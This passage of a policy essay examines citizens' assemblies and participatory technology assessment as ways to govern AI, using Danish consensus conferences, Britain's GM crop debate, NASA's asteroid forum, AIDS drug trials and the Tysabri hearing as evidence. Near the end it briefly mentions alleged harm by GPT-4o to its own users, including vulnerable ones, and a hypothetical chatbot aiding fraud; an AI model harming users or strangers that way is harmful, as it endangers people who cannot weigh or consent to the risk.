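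Landemore and Tang welcome the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators. But they argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if a company engages them and they apply that company's own risk thresholds. An independent assembly could be more credible because its members gain nothing from either side winning. Its members would still depend on experts for the facts, since ordinary citizens can't inspect a training run.

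The argument depends on the numbers in the table. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which takes penalties to escape. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely would value the lead much more. The two sides may therefore disagree about which game they are in, and an assembly would help most if its hearings brought their estimates of the danger closer together.

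In 2021, organizers used a worldwide lottery to form a core assembly of 100 people on climate change, choosing locations with NASA data on population density, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A 100-person assembly that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. It would have about a 75% chance of including nobody from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and would be directly affected by a slowdown in AI development.

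**Independence.** Somebody has to fund and convene the assembly. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota suggested that the United Nations commission the process but leave its design to separate groups. Those in charge would include former assembly members from richer and poorer countries. This would limit governments' influence, though the UN answers to its member states.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from August 2026, proposes a three-stage plan that would involve the companies more closely. Very large numbers of people would first be consulted through the companies' own AI models, and people would then deliberate with one another online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could confirm, change or replace the earlier results. Landemore admits that the first stage would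 be unrepresentative and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The later stages are meant to correct this, but a first draft by the companies' models could still set the agenda for them.

Under the August plan, the result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who ignored it would lose credibility. Landemore adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. Such losses would matter, but governments would have to impose them, and the United States and China have the most chips and computing power to withhold.

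A norm that gains strength over decades may also come too late for a decision about the next few years. DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggested in October 2026 that the European Union give legal force to a global assembly on AI, which could bind any company that wants to sell in Europe. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas propose a more direct role for an assembly at one company, where citizens from all over the world would join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. The assembly would have real power over OpenAI but none over a competitor that kept racing.

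An assembly also meets too slowly to manage an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the assembly set limits in advance and later review whether officials acted legitimately. To keep up with the pace of AI, members might decide what evidence of control developers must show before training a more capable model, and evaluators could then apply that rule quickly.

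### Who accepts the invitation, and who shapes the discussion

If 97 in 100 people decline, the members may differ from the public even when they match it in age and education. For example, they may trust institutions more or have more free time. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* says that organizers can reduce self-selection by paying members and providing childcare and care for elderly relatives. Organizers can also set quotas for opinions, as Britain's climate assembly did for concern about climate change. An assembly on AI could set quotas for how much people use AI and how much they worry about it. These measures help considerably, but they can't correct for differences that nobody thought to measure.

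Organizers also have a great deal of influence, because they write the question, choose the experts and decide which characteristics matter when selecting members. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* compares a mini-public to a map, whose makers must decide which features to show. If an AI company's staff chose the witnesses for a discussion of slower development, even perfectly selected members would hear a slanted case.

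France's climate convention tried to divide this power. A governance committee with representatives of think tanks, unions, businesses and universities set the agenda, and citizens took turns in two of its seats. Three separate guarantors monitored impartiality and reported after every session. But the prime minister had nominated the committee's two chairs, who then appointed 13 others. An assembly on AI would be safer if opposing sides each chose some of the witnesses and assembly members could call others.

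### Answering to people who were not there

Members of a citizens' assembly go home when it ends, so voters can't remove them for a bad decision as they can a politician. Hutton Ferris and Kniess add that elected politicians must consider trade-offs across all policies and build coalitions to sustain a decision, while an assembly looks at one subject. They would leave the biggest questions to parliaments, the smallest to officials, and some of those in between to assemblies. By this standard, how emotionally warm a chatbot should be might suit an assembly, while the question of how fast frontier AI should advance would be too big.

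Landemore could reply that no parliament answers to everyone whom an AI catastrophe could kill. *The Global Climate Assembly* gives practical reasons to prefer an assembly chosen by lottery to a global parliament, whose members would each have an enormous and varied constituency. Such an assembly might also seem less of a challenge to the US Congress, and a single-party state might accept it more easily than a global election. These are good reasons to give a global assembly an advisory role, but they don't make it accountable enough to issue binding decisions.

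The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection. Deliberation changes people's opinions, so the members who vote at the end may no longer think like the public they came from. Everyone else is expected to defer to conclusions they haven't reached themselves. This problem gets worse when the discussion works well. Defenders reply that the public can follow the discussion through the media and see people like themselves learning and changing their minds. That sometimes happens, but Hutton Ferris and Kniess note that most citizens' assemblies get little coverage and few people know about them.

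Choosing an assembly's members by lot doesn't guarantee that the public will agree with them. When governments have put assemblies' proposals to a popular vote, the results have varied. In 2005, 58% of voters in British Columbia supported a new voting system that an assembly of 160 people had recommended, just short of the 60% required. In a second vote four years later, support fell to 39%. In March 2024, large majorities in Ireland rejected two constitutional amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

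A referendum can give an assembly's proposal the authority it lacks, but no government will hold one for every small decision, such as a company retiring a chatbot. A permanent assembly may be a more practical way to build trust in those decisions. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set one up in 2019. Its standing council of citizens, whose members change over time, chooses topics for new assemblies and checks what politicians did with earlier recommendations. A developer would find such a body much harder to ignore than a panel that had already disbanded.

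## Evidence from participatory technology assessment

Participatory technology assessment is organised public deliberation about a technology, meant to inform decisions on it. Governments have used it since the 1980s on subjects from food irradiation to space missions, so researchers can see what officials later did with the advice. Its methods overlap with those of citizens' assemblies, though its panels are often much smaller.

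### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and provide independent advice, as Heierbacher describes in *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board developed the consensus conference, which *The Danish consensus conference* assesses in detail. It usually worked like this:

1. The Board recruited 12 to 16 lay people.
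2. The panel spent two weekends learning about the technology and wrote its own questions.
3. Experts, interest groups and policymakers answered those questions at a public conference, where the panel could press them further.
4. The panel wrote a report, trying to reach agreement through discussion rather than a vote.
5. It presented the report to politicians and the press. Experts could correct factual errors but not the conclusions.

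In 1993, for example, 13 people spent four days at the Danish parliament discussing infertility, according to Participedia.

Because the panel writes the questions, it can challenge assumptions that experts share. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a conference on using environmental economics to make policy. The panel made economists defend the values built into their methods. The economists did so rather badly, and Blok attributes this to their failure to reflect on those values. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study had no such opportunity, because they ranked answers to prompts the company had chosen.

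Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He concluded that the conferences helped parliament assess technology but could not replace its own assessment, and that they were more likely to be effective where civil society was strong. Some of parliament's decisions matched the panels' recommendations. After the first conference, in 1987, parliament kept gene technology in animals out of a national research programme. After one in 1989, it rejected food irradiation except for dried spices. Politicians may already have favoured these decisions, so the matches are only modest evidence that the panels influenced them.

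A panel this small is even less likely than a citizens' assembly to include anyone from a very small group, such as people attached to a chatbot, so it would have to learn about their experience from witnesses. Fixdal (1997) notes in *Consensus conferences as 'extended peer groups'* that it is unclear how to define the affected public.

The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, after more than 20 conferences. A private foundation took over its work, according to Participedia. The Board was respected and had direct access to parliament, but its survival still depended on politicians' willingness to keep it.

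### GM Nation?

Companies and campaigners often treat the people who turn up to a consultation as a sample of the public. Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, GM Nation?, let researchers test this assumption by comparing volunteers with people recruited to resemble the population.

Levidow (2022) describes how many European governments sponsored public participation on GM crops. The British government had particular reasons to try it, because the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official assurances about food and campaigners were destroying trial crops. An advisory commission proposed a debate in 2001, and the government agreed to hold one alongside reviews of the science and the economics. An independent steering board with members from different sides ran the debate.

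*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators of the GM debate, describes how the debate worked. In November 2002, organisers held nine workshops, eight of them with people who weren't already active on the issue, to find out how ordinary people thought about GM. They used these discussions to write the questions for a feedback form. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. About 20,000 people attended more than 600 open meetings, and more than 36,000 returned the form on paper or online.

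According to the Open University, organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten small groups, leaving out anyone with previous involvement. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and in between, members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries. The evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to represent the British public, which included the statements from the feedback form.

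The table compares the forms with the survey. The source for the forms is GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), and the source for the survey is Ipsos' *GM Food*. GMWatch campaigns against GM, but it reprinted this part from the steering board's report.

| Statement | Agreed on the open forms | Agreed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
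| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers, for instance through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment, for instance through less use of pesticides | 14% | 44% |

The volunteers were about as worried about health as the public was, but their views on benefits were very different. Among the volunteers, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The two questions were different, so the gap between 54% and 36% isn't an exact measure of bias, but very few of the volunteers were undecided.

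The large number of forms did not correct this. A random sample of 36,557 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the volunteers' answers on developing countries differed from the public's by 43 points. Women were somewhat more opposed than men and made up 54% of respondents, compared with 51% of the population. Adjusting for this would lower the share of respondents who never wanted GM crops, which was also 54%, by less than half a point.

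To check for bias, the steering board read 200 of the written comments for signs of an organised campaign and found them in only three. It also found that people who had only filled in the form had much the same views as those who had gone to meetings. But most of those who only filled in the form had received it from someone else, who may well have shared their opinions. A *New Scientist* article included in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003) reported that observers at meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. Some groups opposed to GM had urged their members to attend.

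The evaluators attributed this mainly to self-selection. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude that the forms were not fully representative and that public opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), the evaluators thought concern was widespread but outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. Pidgeon and colleagues recommend adding a representative survey to any such exercise that aims to measure public attitudes.

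Surveys are an imperfect measure of public opinion, though. The polling company MORI asked the same question about support for GM food three times in 2003. Opposition was 56% in February, 46% in June and 36% in the evaluators' survey that summer. Opinion may have softened, or the evaluators' long interview may have made people less certain by asking other questions about GM food first. If the evaluators had used February's figure, the volunteers would have looked more typical.

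The 77 recruited people began less certain than the volunteers and more willing to see benefits, but after two weeks they were more worried about most of the risks. The steering board concluded that attitudes harden as people engage with GM. On this reading, the volunteers had reached a view that others would reach if they learned more.

The evidence for this is weak because only 77 people took part, there was no comparison group that went without the discussions, and many participants relied on material from interested parties. Learning about GM seems to have made the participants more cautious without turning them into campaigners, and they did not adopt all of the volunteers' views. They wanted more tests and firm regulation rather than a permanent ban, and their belief that GM could help developing countries, which most volunteers rejected, grew slightly stronger.

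### What the British government did with the debate

Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence minor, because later policy followed other concerns and did not clearly draw on its results. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, thinks the debate helped turn the government away from its original preference.

Both could be partly right. In March 2004 the government published a response and approved one GM maize in principle, relying heavily on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks because it thought the conditions made growing it uneconomic. Supermarkets were already avoiding GM ingredients because customers disliked them. The debate recorded this hostility and may have strengthened it, but customers would have had the same power over supermarkets without a debate.

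The government also couldn't have acted on the volunteers' most popular answer, even though it had asked them an open question. European Union law required it to judge each crop on evidence of harm, so it had no general power to ban GM crops just because people didn't want them.

The debate also ended in July, before the field trial results were due that autumn, so participants couldn't discuss the evidence that mattered most to the decision. According to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), a parliamentary committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said it had too little money and too tight a deadline. The steering board had already got the budget doubled. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government hadn't wanted too many people to get involved.

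Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. The evaluators found that government actions and statements around the time of the debate could have encouraged this cynicism, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. People still valued the chance to take part, and 77% of survey respondents thought similar debates would be useful for other new technologies.

### NASA's asteroid mission

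NASA consulted the public on the much narrower question of whether to capture a whole small asteroid or take a boulder from a large one. It was planning to move the asteroid or boulder into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could study it.

In November 2014, more than 250 people aged 18 to 82 discussed NASA's asteroid mission and related plans in Phoenix, Boston and online, according to CSPO's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. They read background material before comparing the options. They also discussed how to detect asteroids, how to stop one from hitting the earth, and how to get people to Mars. CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, led the network of universities, policy organisations and science centres that ran the forum with NASA.

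Participants favoured the boulder by a wide margin. The organisers gave NASA's managers preliminary results before the decision, and NASA chose the boulder in early 2015 (ASU News, *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, 2015). The full account, Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues' *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), is dated 30 August, months after NASA announced its choice and too late to inform it.

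The forum's influence is hard to judge. ASU News belongs to the university that led the project, so it has a reason to describe the project as a success. NASA's engineers also had technical reasons to prefer the boulder option, which would let them practise skills useful for Mars. The public's preference probably made an attractive option easier to defend. The next administration cancelled the mission in 2017, before it flew.

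Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* raises the question of whether taxpayers should have a say in a programme they fund. Paying taxes is a reasonable basis for having a say in how NASA spends its budget. It is a weaker basis for decisions about planetary defence, because an asteroid could hit people in any country, and the forum included only people in the United States.

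### AIDS activists and drug trials

AIDS activists had much at stake, which the Danish, British and American exercises did not require of their participants. In the 1980s, most people diagnosed with AIDS could expect to die within a few years, and the usual process for testing and approving a drug could take longer.

In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) explains how activists gained influence over American drug trials. They learned enough science to argue with researchers in scientific terms, and they spoke for patients whose cooperation the trials needed. They combined moral arguments with arguments about method and sided with experts who already wanted less restrictive trials.

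Placebo trials show why this worked. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, and some shared pills with one another. A strict design that desperate patients would not follow could therefore produce worse evidence than a looser one they would accept. Besides expressing how strongly they felt, activists gave researchers information they needed about how patients behaved.

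Researchers gave activists seats on the committees that planned trials. Under a policy called parallel track, people who couldn't join a trial could take an experimental drug while the trial continued. According to Health Progress, the median approval time for new drugs had been 22 months, but it was about seven months for the AIDS drugs approved in 1992.

The fastest approval, of the drug AZT, took three and a half months. It came in March 1987, the same month the best-known activist group, ACT UP, formed, so ACT UP can't take credit for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity* describes AZT as the drug that helped start the conflicts over trials and approval. Officials were evidently willing to hurry before the largest protests, though activism probably helped make fast approval a policy rather than an exception.

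AIDS activists didn't speak equally well for everyone with the disease. Many of the most prominent were white, middle-class gay men. Women with AIDS often had illnesses that the official definition left out, so some couldn't get disability benefits. *Litigating Risk* describes how feminist advocates used the law as well as protest to change the science. The government broadened the definition in 1993.

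Activists also sometimes disagreed about how quickly drugs should be approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked regulators not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, until it had been tested in a larger trial. Other activists wanted the drug at once. Early access helps people who may not live to see a trial's results, but it can leave later patients with less evidence about what works. Even people with a very high stake in a decision can therefore disagree about what their interests require.

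### The return of Tysabri

Tysabri (natalizumab), a drug for multiple sclerosis, is the clearest case of patients asking a regulator to let them take a dangerous product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004. The manufacturers withdrew it three months later, after three people in its trials developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. Researchers re-examined the other trial participants, found no more cases, and estimated the risk of PML at about one in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment.

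In March 2006 the FDA held a two-day meeting of its outside advisers. Wray reports in *PR View* that more than 40 patients came, mostly to ask for the drug's return. One speaker said that "each MS patient has the right to make an informed choice", BioWorld reported. The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML in a trial, opposed them. A doctor who had treated one of the dead patients said that her MS diagnosis had never been clearly established. If that is right, she took a serious risk for a drug she may not have needed.

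The advisers voted unanimously to bring Tysabri back with a mandatory patient register, but only 7–5 to let people use it before trying other treatments, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was more cautious than that narrow majority. It allowed the drug back that June with its strongest warning, and generally recommended it only for patients whom other treatments had failed.

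It is unclear how much the testimony mattered. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri* says pressure for the drug's return came from patients and from neurologists impressed by its results. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, attributes the unanimous vote to evidence that the drug reduced relapses. The patients may have mattered most in judging whether fewer relapses are worth a one in 1,000 risk of a deadly infection, a question the trials couldn't answer.

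Doctors have since recorded more than 800 cases of PML in people taking Tysabri, so the advisers were right that the danger was real. The register helped researchers learn who was most at risk. Since 2012, doctors have been able to use a blood test to identify patients at much lower risk.

### Patients who bear the risk themselves

Tysabri is a weak precedent for letting dependent users keep a risky chatbot, because PML harms only the patient who takes the drug. If 1,000 informed patients each accept a one in 1,000 risk, about one of them will develop PML, having judged the drug worth the danger. A chatbot that helps criminals write fraud messages will mostly harm strangers who gained nothing from it and for whom its users can't consent.

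Antibiotics are a closer comparison for the fraud case. Taking them unnecessarily may reassure a patient, but it breeds resistant bacteria that can kill other people. Doctors should listen to a patient who wants antibiotics, but the patient's wishes can't settle how freely doctors prescribe them.

A regulator can also control a risk to patients in ways that don't work for third parties. The FDA could require every Tysabri patient to register, read a warning and report symptoms, but no company could register everyone who might receive a fraudulent message.

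GPT-4o falls somewhere between Tysabri and antibiotics, because much of the alleged harm fell on its own users. Those users therefore have a stronger claim to decide for themselves than users of a chatbot that endangers strangers. But MS patients taking Tysabri had a doctor, a diagnosis and an estimate of the risk. Nobody had a comparable estimate for GPT-4o, and a child or a person in a suicidal crisis may not be able to weigh one.

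Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, warns against confusing stakeholders with the public. The Tysabri hearing largely avoided this mistake. Patients told the advisers what the disease and the drug were like, and nobody had to treat them as representative of Americans in general. GM Nation? encouraged the confusion by letting campaigners and curious citizens fill in the same form and then counting their answers together.

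### Timing, recipients and answers

Public advice was most likely to affect decisions when it came before a commitment was hard to reverse. When they received the public's advice, NASA's managers hadn't yet chosen a mission, and the Danish parliament could still change how it spent research money. By the time of GM Nation?, companies had developed the crops and the government had spent years testing them.

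Consulting early has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects yet, and once they are known, changing it is expensive. Pidgeon favours what he calls "upstream" engagement, before major applications or controversy. But in a British survey he cites from January 2004, only 19% of people could give any definition of nanotechnology. People consulted that early need time to learn, as the Danish panels had. Before training a new model, an AI developer could ask the public what evidence of safety to require of it, while a demanding answer would still be relatively cheap to follow.

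The advice also needs a recipient who can act on it. NASA's managers could choose between two missions, and the FDA could approve or refuse a drug, but GM Nation? reported to a government constrained by European law and supermarkets. Advice addressed to "the AI industry" would have no such recipient, since each company could wait for the others to act.

When an institution has to respond to advice, outsiders can see whether it took the advice seriously. The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers, but their vote and its decision are both public. The British government responded in writing to the GM Nation? debate, so critics could compare its reasons with what people had said. The debate still wasn't influential, so a duty to respond seems useful but far from sufficient.

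Powerful allies may have mattered as much as good timing in these cases. Drug companies, like AIDS activists, wanted faster approvals, and Tysabri's makers wanted to sell it again. NASA's engineers had their own reasons to like the boulder option. These few cases are also among the best known, partly because action followed the public's advice, so they probably make such advice look more effective than it usually is.

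When OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, no regulator had to hold a hearing where users attached to the model and families of people it had allegedly harmed could both speak.
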